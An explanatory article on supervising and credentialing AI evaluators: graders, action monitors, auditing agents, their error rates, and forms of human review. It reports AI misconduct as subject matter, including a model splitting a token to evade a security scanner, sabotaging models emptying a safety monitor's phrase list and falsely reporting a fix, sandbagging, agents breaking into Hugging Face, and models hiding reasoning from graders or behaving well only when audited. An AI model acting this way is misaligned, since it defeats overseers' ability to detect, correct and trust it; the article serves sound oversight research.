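# Supervised delegation and credentialing of AI evaluators

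## AI systems that evaluate other AI systems

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges the output or conduct of another system or of a person. Most current ones are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They receive a record of what the evaluated system did, with instructions on what to look for. Developers use them to mark answers, monitor AI agents (systems that carry out tasks themselves, for example by running commands on a computer), test new models before release and review records after an incident. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) lists how existing Claude models help Anthropic, their developer, build new ones. They generate training data and write research code. They also act as evaluators when they monitor the agents running on company infrastructure and assess the alignment of new models, meaning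 roughly whether those models behave as their developers intend.

AI evaluators make mistakes, and they often produce more findings than people can read. Supervised delegation is one way to manage these problems. An AI evaluator gets a defined task, and a named person keeps the authority to check, correct and withdraw the evaluator. A credential would record that, based on evidence, a specified evaluator is permitted to do a specified task under specified supervision. No general credential seems to exist as of October 2026. Evaluators are in daily use, and a handful of error rates have been published. Some older fields, such as automated marking and the reading of medical images, have faced the same problem for longer.

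### Graders, monitors, auditing agents and analysts

An AI grader takes an answer and a marking scheme and returns a score. In *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of whether AI systems can replicate AI research, the marking scheme is a tree of requirements, and the grader assesses each requirement at the end of a branch separately. For each one, it receives the research paper, the whole scheme, the requirement and the submitted code. Submissions are often too long for the grader's context window, so it first ranks the files by relevance and keeps the top ten. It then decides whether the submission meets the requirement, and these decisions are combined into the score people use to compare models.

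An AI grader's results depend as much on its instructions as on the model used. Treutlein and colleagues asked the same grader two different questions to measure how often some deliberately corrupted models sabotaged their work. When asked for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, the grader found some even in the harmless comparison models. It found none in those models when asked only for clear signals, such as destructive actions that no mistake could explain.

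A monitor works while the evaluated system is still acting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that allows or blocks actions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Reading files and editing inside the user's project need no check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions that could do real damage go to a classifier built on a Claude model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and tool outputs because hostile instructions tend to arrive in them. The classifier's first pass gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second pass reasons through the same material only if the first flags the action. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty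 in a session, the agent stops and the user is brought in. Passing a case to a person in this way is called escalation.

Anthropic made this monitor the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, and part of its evidence came from a grader. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a model re-scored sessions the company's safety systems had already flagged, rating from 0 to 10 both how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. Anthropic gives no error rate for the grader.

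OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that split an access token into two fragments and rebuilt it at run time so that a security scanner would not detect it. Because each step could look acceptable by itself, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. OpenAI reports that, in a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before and missed only low-severity actions, but it published no error rates.

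Other monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. This finding seems at odds with Anthropic's choice to hide the agent's prose from its classifier, though Anthropic treats the two methods as complementary. Watching actions may catch a model that breaks a rule while concealing its reasoning, and reading the chain of thought may reveal a problem when the actions look harmless.

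An auditing agent sets up situations in which a model might misbehave, rather than waiting for it to do so in use. For Anthropic's audits before release, an agent named Petri works from about 700 seed instructions and produces about 2,100 transcripts of the evaluated model's behaviour. It scores them on dimensions such as misaligned behaviour and writes a summary report. A researcher uses the scores and report to judge whether the model is safe to deploy, but also has to read some of the transcripts, because the report and average scores alone were not enough in a blind test. In 2025 Anthropic also described an investigator agent, with tools for searching training data and inspecting a model's internal workings, and an agent that designs, runs and analyses tests for a behaviour a researcher names.

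An AI analyst reads the record of what other AI systems did after the event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, sent a small team to find out what the agents had done and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. AI analysts read this material and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, along with a small number of excerpts for people to inspect. The investigation led to a public account of the incident.

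In these examples, only the monitor acts before a person has checked its output. If it wrongly allows a command, the command runs, whereas a person who checks a wrong score or a bad summary can still catch the error before it affects a decision.

### Why people hand the work over

The most obvious reason to use AI evaluators is the volume of material. Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR considers that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI help. The investigation used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

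Speed makes monitoring difficult. Each of an AI agent's commands waits until somebody approves it, and a programmer may get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of them. This suggests that many people approve requests without reading them, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

Expert evaluators are expensive and can tire of repetitive work. *PaperBench* puts the cost of its AI grader at about $66 per submission, much cheaper and faster than hiring a specialist. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* discusses an OpenAI benchmark made of real professional tasks, and calls the cost of having experts write and grade such tasks prohibitive for anyone without OpenAI's money. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski,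 Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for twelve weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts tired of repetitive rating tasks, and the team combined their input with the developers' own judgment and scores from a language model.

Anthropic also gives a methodological reason for using AI auditors. One way to test an audit is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether the auditors find it. A person who has learned the answer can't take the test again, and there are too few expert auditors to use new ones each time. Developers can instead start many copies of an auditing agent from the same state and compare the results.

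None of this shows that the delegated work is as good as the work it replaces. Transformer describes a benchmark whose makers don't consider its automated grader a full substitute for experts, and Szymanski and colleagues cite earlier research in which language-model judges shared the biases of the models they assessed. The usual argument for delegating is that nobody would otherwise do the work, or do it in time, but how much to trust the results depends on their error rates.

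### Measuring an evaluator's mistakes

Suppose that an evaluator goes through 1,000 transcripts and that 10 of them contain a real problem. The share of cases in which the problem is really present is the prevalence, here 1%. For the evaluator's errors, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, offer realistic rates. At a setting where 5% of harmless transcripts raised a false alarm, the strongest AI auditors caught around 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it is able to do. (Most of that sandbagging came from models under instruction to do it, so the rate for spontaneous cases could differ.) With those rates, and one count rounded to a whole transcript, the 1,000 cases fall out like this:

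| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem present | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No problem | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

Suppose an evaluator reviews 1,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain real problems, and flags 8 of those 10 along with 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Its miss rate, the share of real problems it fails to flag, is 20%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless transcripts it flags, is about 5%. The person reading the flags also needs to know how many are correct. Only 8 of the 58 are, about 14%, because there are 99 harmless transcripts for every bad one. If half the transcripts were bad, the same evaluator would flag about 425, and about 400 of those flags, or 94%, would be correct. A test set with a high proportion of bad examples will therefore make an evaluator's flags look far more trustworthy than they will be in ordinary use.

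Lowering a monitor's false alarm rate usually raises its miss rate. In Claude Code's monitor, the quick first pass alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real calls but misses on only 52 dangerous actions, so the miss rate is much less certain. The share of blocks that are correct also depends on how common dangerous calls are. If, hypothetically, one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the two-pass monitor would make about 8 correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones in 10,000 calls.

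Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are better suited to estimating how common a behaviour is than to catching every instance of it. The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Anyone who knows both error rates can work back from the number of flags:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

For the table, this gives a prevalence of (0.058 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 1%, without anyone needing to know which flags were right. When problems are this rare, though, the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 5.5% rather than 5%, the estimated prevalence from the same 58 flags would be 0.4%.

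Many papers report a simpler measure, the percentage of cases on which the evaluator agrees with people. If human reviewers had labelled all 1,000 transcripts correctly, the evaluator in the table would agree with them 94.8% of the time. An evaluator that never flags anything would score higher, at 99%, despite being useless.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It asks how often two judges would agree if each kept to their usual proportion of flags but handed them out at random:

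κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the evaluator that never flags, chance agreement is 99%, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0. For the evaluator in the table, chance agreement is 93.3% (0.058 × 0.01 for both flagging a case, plus 0.942 × 0.99 for neither flagging it), and kappa is about 0.22. Kappa therefore ranks these two evaluators correctly, but it also depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are bad. If half the cases were bad, the same evaluator with the same error rates would score 0.75, so kappas from different sets of cases are hard to compare.

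*Idea2Plan* (2025) is a benchmark of research plans written by AI systems. Two annotators agreed on 88.4% of its yes-or-no marking questions, for a kappa of 0.768, which implies a chance agreement of 50%. On the same questions, the AI graders all gave unearned credit more often than they withheld earned credit. If graders are meant to catch unmet requirements, this leniency is a tendency to miss them, and neither raw agreement nor kappa would show it.

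Disagreement among human experts also limits what such a comparison can prove. In *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, the two best AI judges reached kappas of about 0.60 with experts over 101 tasks, while the experts reached 0.589 with each other. The AI judges therefore agreed with the experts about as well as a second expert did, but when experts disagree this much, their judgments can't show who was right when an AI judge and an expert differed. Finding out requires testing the evaluator on known-answer cases, for which someone has established the correct judgment independently of it.

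### What a supervisor has to decide

The first decision is what to delegate, because the same evaluator can be good enough for some tasks and not for others. Anthropic lets its monitor allow or block most commands without human involvement, but recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Someone also has to decide what a person reviews before anyone relies on the output. In the table, a person could read all 58 flags in reasonable time and discard the 50 false ones, but this would not uncover the 2 missed problems among the 942 unflagged transcripts.

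What evidence is enough for an AI evaluator to earn permission? The 52 dangerous actions Anthropic collected came from real sessions, which makes them valuable but also explains why there are so few. Staged cases are easier to collect in quantity, but they may not resemble real ones.

Permission also has to end at some point. The 17% miss rate was measured on a classifier running on one particular Claude model with one set of instructions. By August 2026 Anthropic had changed what information the classifier receives, after an outside firm found attacks that got past it. The change was meant to improve the classifier, and it did so on the firm's synthetic attacks, but the old error rates then described a monitor that Anthropic no longer ran. A supervisor needs to decide in advance whether a change of that size calls for a new test.

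## Delegation and degrees of supervision

A supervisor can settle many of these questions before the evaluator starts work by writing down what it may do and who answers for it. For example, a company might test a coding agent by asking it to repair faulty programs. Each program comes with tests, and the agent's score is the share that pass after the repair. The agent could cheat by rewriting the tests instead of the program, so the company has an AI evaluator read each transcript and discards the score if the evaluator judges that the agent cheated.

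### The parts of supervised delegation

The task is the judgment the evaluator has to make, in this case whether the agent raised its score in a way the instructions forbid. The scope is where the permission applies, such as transcripts of this one agent working in two programming languages. The company also has to list the tools and data the evaluator may use. For example, the evaluator might be able to read the transcript, the instructions and the original tests, and run those tests in an isolated copy of the program, but not edit the table of scores.

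A named supervisor, perhaps the engineer who runs the tests, is responsible for the results. The required review covers what she must check before anyone relies on a verdict, for example every finding of cheating and a sample of the other transcripts. The conditions for escalation specify which cases the evaluator must pass to her undecided, such as those with a damaged transcript or with instructions that don't specify whether the agent may edit tests. She also needs the power to withdraw the evaluator. If only the team whose deadline depends on the evaluator can switch it off, she has authority mostly in name only.

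Published frameworks include some of these parts. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose recording an agent's objectives, constraints, permissions and settings when it starts. They illustrate the framework with an agent that answers customer email but don't claim to have tested it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, propose a form for documenting each method of supervision. The form covers when the method operates, which risks it addresses, what people do, what conditions the method depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. It has no line for the supervisor's name, but the line on failure is a useful addition to any list of powers and duties.

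Some uses of an AI evaluator fall outside this definition. If the engineer asks for every command that touched a test file and reads the results herself, she is using a tool, because she still makes every judgment. If verdicts go straight into the score table and nobody has the authority to change them, the company has fully automated the work. Deference, which means relying on verdicts without reviewing them case by case, is harder to distinguish from supervised delegation because it depends on how people use their powers. A supervisor who could correct any verdict but accepts them all unread is deferring.

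### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood reviewed writing on management and AI and found that many writers use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. They propose distinguishing the two mainly by timing. Control operates before or during a system's work, through technical limits or operational decisions, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or through policy and governance, and mostly serves to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid them in future. They call the two together "supervision".

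In the coding case, denying the evaluator access to the score table is control, and so is requiring the engineer to approve a finding of cheating before the company discards a score. The engineer exercises oversight when she reads a sample of last month's verdicts.

The distinction between oversight and control depends on where one draws the boundaries of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line whose inspector rejects faulty products. The inspector oversees the line after it has done its work if the two count as separate systems, but is a control inside the system if they count as one. Similarly, an AI evaluator that reads finished transcripts oversees the coding agent, but it is also a control on the scoring if no score counts until the evaluator gives its verdict. The company has to choose one description and state it, since the choice can affect how people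 manage the system.

Some oversight achieves nothing without control. Red-teaming, or attacking a system before release to find its weaknesses, prevents harm only if somebody can then fix or restrict the system. Similarly, a test that reveals which cases an evaluator gets wrong is of little use if the company can't keep the evaluator from judging them. Oversight can also repair mistakes only if they are reversible. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but by the time the company restores a score it wrongly discarded, it may have chosen a different agent.

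Neither kind of supervision works if the person can't recognise an error. Manheim and Homewood warn that putting a human "in the loop" may add only the appearance of oversight when the person's job is to approve what a computer has already decided. They want developers to argue, for each risk, that their supervision is sufficient, and they accept that this won't be possible for some systems. Some systems act too fast for a person to intervene. Others make changes that even their developers don't understand well enough to judge in real time, and Manheim and Homewood think this is often true of AI-written changes to complex software.

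### From suggestion to sampling

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five levels, each named after the user's role. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. They treat this as a choice separate from capability, so the same model could work at any of the five levels. Their example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, but the levels can also describe how much of the judging a supervisor leaves to an AI evaluator.

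At level 1 the user is an operator. The engineer plans the investigation and reads the transcript, and the evaluator helps when she asks. It might list the commands that changed a test file or suggest a passage to read. She decides whether cheating occurred. This level suits high-stakes work that requires expertise, but it saves the least time.

At level 2 she becomes a collaborator. She and the evaluator plan the work together and split it. The evaluator reads the long command log while she compares the old tests with the new ones. Each can see the other's progress. She can edit its notes or take over its part at any point.

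At level 3, the engineer is a consultant and no longer does the work directly. The evaluator plans the investigation, reads everything and drafts the verdict, but it asks her for knowledge it lacks. For example, it might find that the agent deleted a faulty test and ask her whether the instructions allowed this. She can request changes or make the evaluator repeat a step, but she can't rewrite the draft herself.

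Level 4 makes the engineer an approver. She specifies in advance that any finding of cheating needs her consent, and the evaluator otherwise contacts her only when it gets stuck. She receives a finished verdict to accept or reject, rather than the open question about the deleted test that a level 3 consultant would receive. Feng and colleagues recommend this level for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, but they list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem with it. Another weakness in the coding case is that the engineer never sees the transcripts that the evaluator clears.

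At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but can't otherwise intervene. The evaluator would decide every case, and the engineer could discover a wrong verdict without being able to correct it. Supervised delegation therefore has to stay below this level. If the AI decides and a person samples the results afterwards, the arrangement belongs somewhere between levels 4 and 5, provided the person can reverse the verdicts she checks.

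Checking a sample of verdicts corrects few individual mistakes. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure of supervision where nothing better exists. If the engineer reads a random 10% of verdicts, recognises 80% of the wrong ones she reads and corrects 90% of those, she fixes 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 7%, of the evaluator's mistakes. Reading every verdict would raise this to 72%, if she stayed equally careful. The better reason to sample is that a few wrong verdicts can reveal a fault that affects many more.

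Feng and colleagues see a case for level 5 when the material is so complex that the user's involvement would make the result worse. This argument is awkward when applied to an evaluator, because if the engineer can't follow a transcript well enough to improve on the verdict, she also can't tell from the transcript whether the verdict is right. The company would need other evidence that the evaluator is reliable, such as its results on cases with known answers.

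They also suggest a way to find an agent's level. Testers first run it on a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it reaches that rate. The company would learn how much help an evaluator needs to do the task, but not how much supervision it needs given the harm its mistakes could cause. An evaluator might judge 95% of transcripts correctly by itself and still need approval for each finding of cheating if one false finding could end a project.

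Manheim and Homewood raise a more general objection to scales of this kind, which is that levels of autonomy focus on who decides and who acts, and neglect how people come to understand the situation. Two approvers at level 4 have the same formal power, but one may receive the verdict with the relevant commands and both versions of the tests, while the other receives only the word "cheated". So a company that reports "level 4" has said little about whether its supervisor could catch a mistake.

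### Rules for the evaluator

Some rules apply to the evaluator at every level. Most are justified by arguments about what would go wrong without them, and few are supported by measured evidence.

An evaluator shouldn't assign itself tasks. If the evaluator in the coding case noticed a security flaw and began judging transcripts for such flaws too, its new verdicts would look as authoritative as the old ones, although nobody had measured its errors on that task. If it could choose its own cases, it could also skip transcripts that it handles badly. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent might deliberately and gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions, though they cite no case of this. An evaluator can still propose an extra check, but a person should assign it.

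The rule against grading one's own output prevents an evaluator from approving its own errors. The closest written parallel comes from the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA), which accredits programmes that certify people. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Certification Programs* (2025) requires a firewall between AI that creates or delivers preparatory material and AI involved in certification decisions, partly because secret exam questions could leak into the preparatory material. The firewall is therefore a precedent for separating roles, but it isn't evidence that AI systems grade their own work badly.

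It is also unclear what counts as an AI system's own output. Under a narrow reading, the rule would bar only the session that produced the work from judging it. Another copy of the same model could then judge the work, even though it could share the first copy's blind spots. A broad reading would bar every model from the same developer, which would rule out much of the evaluation that Anthropic does with Claude. A company that adopts the rule should say which reading it means.

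Limits on access stop an evaluator from altering what it judges or leaking confidential material. They can also preserve evidence of a model's misbehaviour. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader sees the chain of thought, the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it and misbehave anyway. Monitors that read the chain of thought would then catch less misbehaviour. As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice was not to show automated graders the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. A monitor can safely read it as long as the monitor's verdicts don't feed back into training.

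OpenAI had already departed from this practice by accident. Its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reports a limited amount of chain-of-thought grading that affected released models. The company corrected the training process and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Even so, the episode suggests that a written limit on access needs to be backed by a technical check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

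Preserved evidence and logs guard against different failures. The evidence is the coding agent's original transcript, along with the tests as they stood before and after its work. If the company kept only the evaluator's summary, nobody could later check whether it was accurate. The log records what the evaluator did, and could show that it read only half of a transcript before clearing the agent. Cheng and colleagues propose logging an agent's actions, tool use and intermediate outputs, together with any human approvals and overrides. The human decisions belong in the log because a supervisor may change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

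Requiring an evaluator to report uncertainty keeps its guesses from being mistaken for findings. An evaluator that may answer only "cheated" or "did not cheat" will give one of those answers even when part of the transcript is missing, so it should also be able to say that it can't tell, and why. In the framework of Cheng and colleagues, low-confidence actions may need a person's authorisation. This doesn't address mistakes that the evaluator makes confidently, and Feng and colleagues list how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval as another open problem. In the email example from Cheng and colleagues, a language model judges whether the condition for involving a person has been met, so a supervisor would need to know how often that judgment is wrong.

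Finally, people should make some decisions themselves. The evaluator may conclude that the coding agent changed the tests, but a person should decide whether to discard the score or delay a product because of it. Otherwise a mistaken verdict could have serious consequences that no one chose. The NCCA lets AI help detect irregularities during an exam but does not let it end or invalidate the exam by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to outside customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review such determinations and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, wording that leaves open which determinations reach either body.

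### Two written rules compared

The EU's AI Act and the NCCA's guidance both include some of these principles. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's human oversight rule as amended to 27 July 2026, covers only high-risk AI systems. It comes into force on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. It doesn't specifically mention AI evaluators, so it would cover the evaluator in the coding case only if the Act classed it as high-risk. The NCCA's guidance already applies to the programmes it accredits, and the NCCA can base accreditation decisions on it.

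| | Article 14 | NCCA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The provider builds in oversight measures, identifies measures for the deployer, or both | The certification programme |
| What overseers must understand | The system's capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output | The system's capabilities and limits, and how to interpret and apply its output |
| Over-reliance on AI | Overseers must be able to remain aware of it | No matching clause |
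| Overriding the system | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse any output, or decide not to use the system | Staff override recommendations when necessary |
| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt | No matching clause |
| Checks before a decision takes effect | Two competent people verify certain biometric identifications | A human-led review of every adverse decision, and human approval of final certification decisions |
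| Checks afterwards | No sampling requirement | Periodic audits, with random or targeted samples |
| Records | No clause in this article | Programmes document AI-generated decisions so that others can audit them |

The two texts differ most in what they require people to do. Article 14 mainly concerns design. The provider must supply a system that people can monitor, interpret and override, "as appropriate and proportionate", and a system could meet that requirement even if its overseers never overrode it. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies' guidance, by contrast, requires qualified people to validate all AI-assisted decisions.

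Article 14 comes closest to this in its clause on biometric identification, which means identifying a person by physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The clause requires separate verification but not a blind check, in which each person would judge the case before seeing the AI's match.

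The NCCA guidance requires people to validate every decision, but it also says that audits don't require real-time monitoring of every decision and that people need not review every score individually. These passages are compatible if validation means approving the scoring process and the final result, and checking a sample of the scores in between. Under the guidance, a candidate whom the AI would fail gets a human-led review before the decision becomes final, but a candidate it would wrongly pass may get no individual review of the score. In the coding case, the same policy would protect agents from false findings of cheating but would not catch cheating that the AI evaluator missed.

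Neither text sets a maximum acceptable miss rate or false-alarm rate, a sample size, or the time a reviewer should spend on a case. Neither requires blind checks, and both leave open whether an updated model must be retested before people rely on it again. Article 26(2) of the Act adds to Article 14 by requiring deployers to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't define how much competence is necessary, and the NCCA doesn't define "qualified" for this purpose either. The NCCA asks for audits "at appropriate intervals", so a programme that sampled one score in a thousand and another that sampled half of them could both arguably comply.

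## Review before reliance

Review before reliance is a required check that somebody completes before a company acts on an AI evaluator's output. The company could be about to release a model because an auditing agent found nothing alarming, close an alert because a monitor rated it harmless, or publish an AI analyst's finding about an incident. No single standard of thoroughness would suit every check, because the same output can support acts with very different consequences.

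### Matching the review to the act

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a transcript contains no sign of sabotage. If a researcher uses this verdict to decide which transcripts to leave until last, a mistake does little harm. If the company uses it, along with 2,000 others, to justify releasing the model, a mistake could harm customers, and withdrawing the model later wouldn't undo what it had already done. A false published finding is somewhat easier to fix, although many of its readers will never see the correction. Clearing an alert has no visible effect, but it usually ends the investigation, so nobody may ever look at the case again.

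The depth of review should therefore depend on how much harm the act could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper about the time AI assistance saves, offers a way to calculate this. Suppose an output is wrong with probability q. A mistake costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it gets through. If there is a mistake, the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance that she still hasn't found it falls exponentially as she searches. The checking time that minimises the expected total cost is then

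V = κ ln(q(c − R) / κ)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, and an error rate of 10%, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each output. If an undetected mistake cost ten times as much, she should spend about 24 minutes. Doubling her time in this way would cut the share of outputs that go out wrong from about 0.85% to 0.08%.

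The formula assumes that the harm can be measured in minutes of repair work, and that a reviewer who keeps searching will eventually find the mistake. Both assumptions fail for some of the most serious decisions. An irreversible harm has no repair time, and a reviewer might read a transcript for days without recognising sabotage that resembles an honest mistake. More time with the same evidence won't help her, so the company needs a different form of review or should not act on the output.

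The review must also be able to stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. If a model goes live at noon whether or not the reviewer has approved it, her review is only advisory.

### Five forms of review

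Suppose an evaluator has scored 2,100 transcripts of one model's behaviour, 20 of which contain real sabotage, and has written a report. A reviewer now has to check the evaluator's work.

She could redo the work by reading the original transcripts and reaching her own verdicts, ideally blind. This can reveal false alarms and missed problems, but not mistakes that she would make too. If she disagrees with the evaluator, somebody still has to establish who is right. Redoing the work also takes as much effort as doing the job without AI, and METR's investigators could not have reread every Hugging Face transcript in the time they had. It therefore makes most sense for the few cases on which a serious decision depends.

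Tracing each claim to its evidence is quicker. To check a claim that the model deleted a log file, the reviewer opens the transcript at the cited point and looks for the command. She can catch invented quotations, misread commands and conclusions that go beyond the evidence, provided the evaluator recorded where it found each item. Tracing doesn't reveal omissions, because a report could leave out all 20 bad transcripts and still contain only true sentences. A claim that the model never sabotaged anything is also hard to trace, because the evidence for it is the whole set of transcripts.

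A random sample includes cleared transcripts as well as flagged ones, so it can uncover some of these omissions. It also lets the reviewer estimate how often the evaluator is wrong, and a larger sample makes that estimate more precise. Sampling works badly for rare problems. If she reads 50 of the 2,100 transcripts at random, she has only about a 38% chance of seeing any of the 20 bad ones.

With the same effort, she could read the 50 transcripts that the evaluator scored highest for sabotage. If the evaluator ranked all 20 bad transcripts near the top, she would see every one. This can work even when the evaluator's written conclusions are wrong, as long as its scores put the cases in roughly the right order. It fails if the evaluator misclassified the sabotage as honest error and gave it low scores. She also can't estimate how common sabotage is from these transcripts alone, because they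 were selected for their high scores.

Finally, she could ask a second AI to check the first. It can reread all 2,100 transcripts and may catch slips such as a miscopied number. If the two systems disagree about a case, she has a reason to look at it herself. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially between copies of one model. She also needs to know how often the second AI makes mistakes, or she will be relying on another evaluator whose accuracy she doesn't know.

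These methods miss different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. Before publishing an incident report, for instance, a company might trace every claim to its source, redo the judgments that assign blame, and sample the transcripts that its AI analysts set aside.

### Anthropic's blind audit

Treutlein and colleagues tested one such combination in January 2026. They gave an auditor five versions of an internal Claude model, three that sabotaged Anthropic's work and two that were benign. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did. In one case, a user asked one of them to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. The model changed the functions that load the monitor's list of deceptive phrases so that they returned an empty list, then reported that it had fixed the service.

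Petri, Anthropic's auditing agent, ran with its usual pre-release audit settings of about 700 seed instructions and about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, a researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

Bowman identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% and would have tried hard to block their broad deployment. He was less certain about the benign models, but put the chance for each below 50%. Both behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and one had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. He found no further clear examples of sabotage in either. In a real audit, he would have followed up on these warning signs.

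The auditing agent by itself identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its report on that model contained clear examples of sabotage, and the model's average scores were clearly higher than those of the benign models. Neither the reports nor the average scores distinguished the other two saboteurs from the benign models.

The agent's scores and summaries of individual transcripts nonetheless flagged the sabotage correctly almost every time. But when the agent combined thousands of transcripts into one report and one set of averages, the report omitted these findings. They also hardly changed the averages, possibly because so many other transcripts, including those of the benign models, showed erratic but less specific misbehaviour.

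An average can hide a serious problem. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2. The overall average is 2.07, which a benign but slightly more erratic model could easily match. Sorting the transcripts by score would put those 20 at the top.

Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading high-scoring transcripts. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" were useful alongside the more obvious categories, which suggests that a reviewer should sort by several measures. During the two hours, he still missed one saboteur model's statement that it planned to insert vulnerabilities into Anthropic's code, which it wrote when the agent prompted it to continue a sentence about its next deployment.

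Treutlein and colleagues believe the agent would have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved much better than any of the five. But the two benign models also scored worse than the released version. An unusually high average can therefore show that something is wrong with a model without showing that it is a saboteur.

The test was small, with only five models and one auditor. Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, although the specific examples Bowman found make luck an unlikely explanation. A bigger limitation is that all three saboteurs sometimes sabotaged openly. A model that only did slightly worse work than it could might leave no single incriminating transcript. Auditors would then have to compare its performance across many tasks, which the researchers had not seen their current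 agents do effectively.

The saboteurs were also easier to catch because they misbehaved in some programming tasks that had nothing to do with Anthropic. The agent got incriminating statements from them by writing the beginning of a model's reply and by reading its private reasoning. These techniques might fail on a more realistic saboteur. The researchers doubt that the techniques decided the result, because Bowman also found sabotage in the actions of all three models. A model that recognises an audit could behave well until it is deployed.

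The experiment gives Anthropic a good reason to have somebody read the highest-scoring transcripts before it releases a model. The researchers conclude that the audit still needs a person, but they didn't test whether a second AI could have done the same reading. The result therefore mainly shows that a person or an AI has to check more than the report and the averages.

### An AI reviewer that didn't look

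An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* tested AI review directly. The reviewers were AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about human reviewers. Lijo gave a Claude model short financial briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' accounts. Some briefs contained one wrong figure, such as a number from another period or company. The reviewer's tool showed one line of one company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups covered every line it needed.

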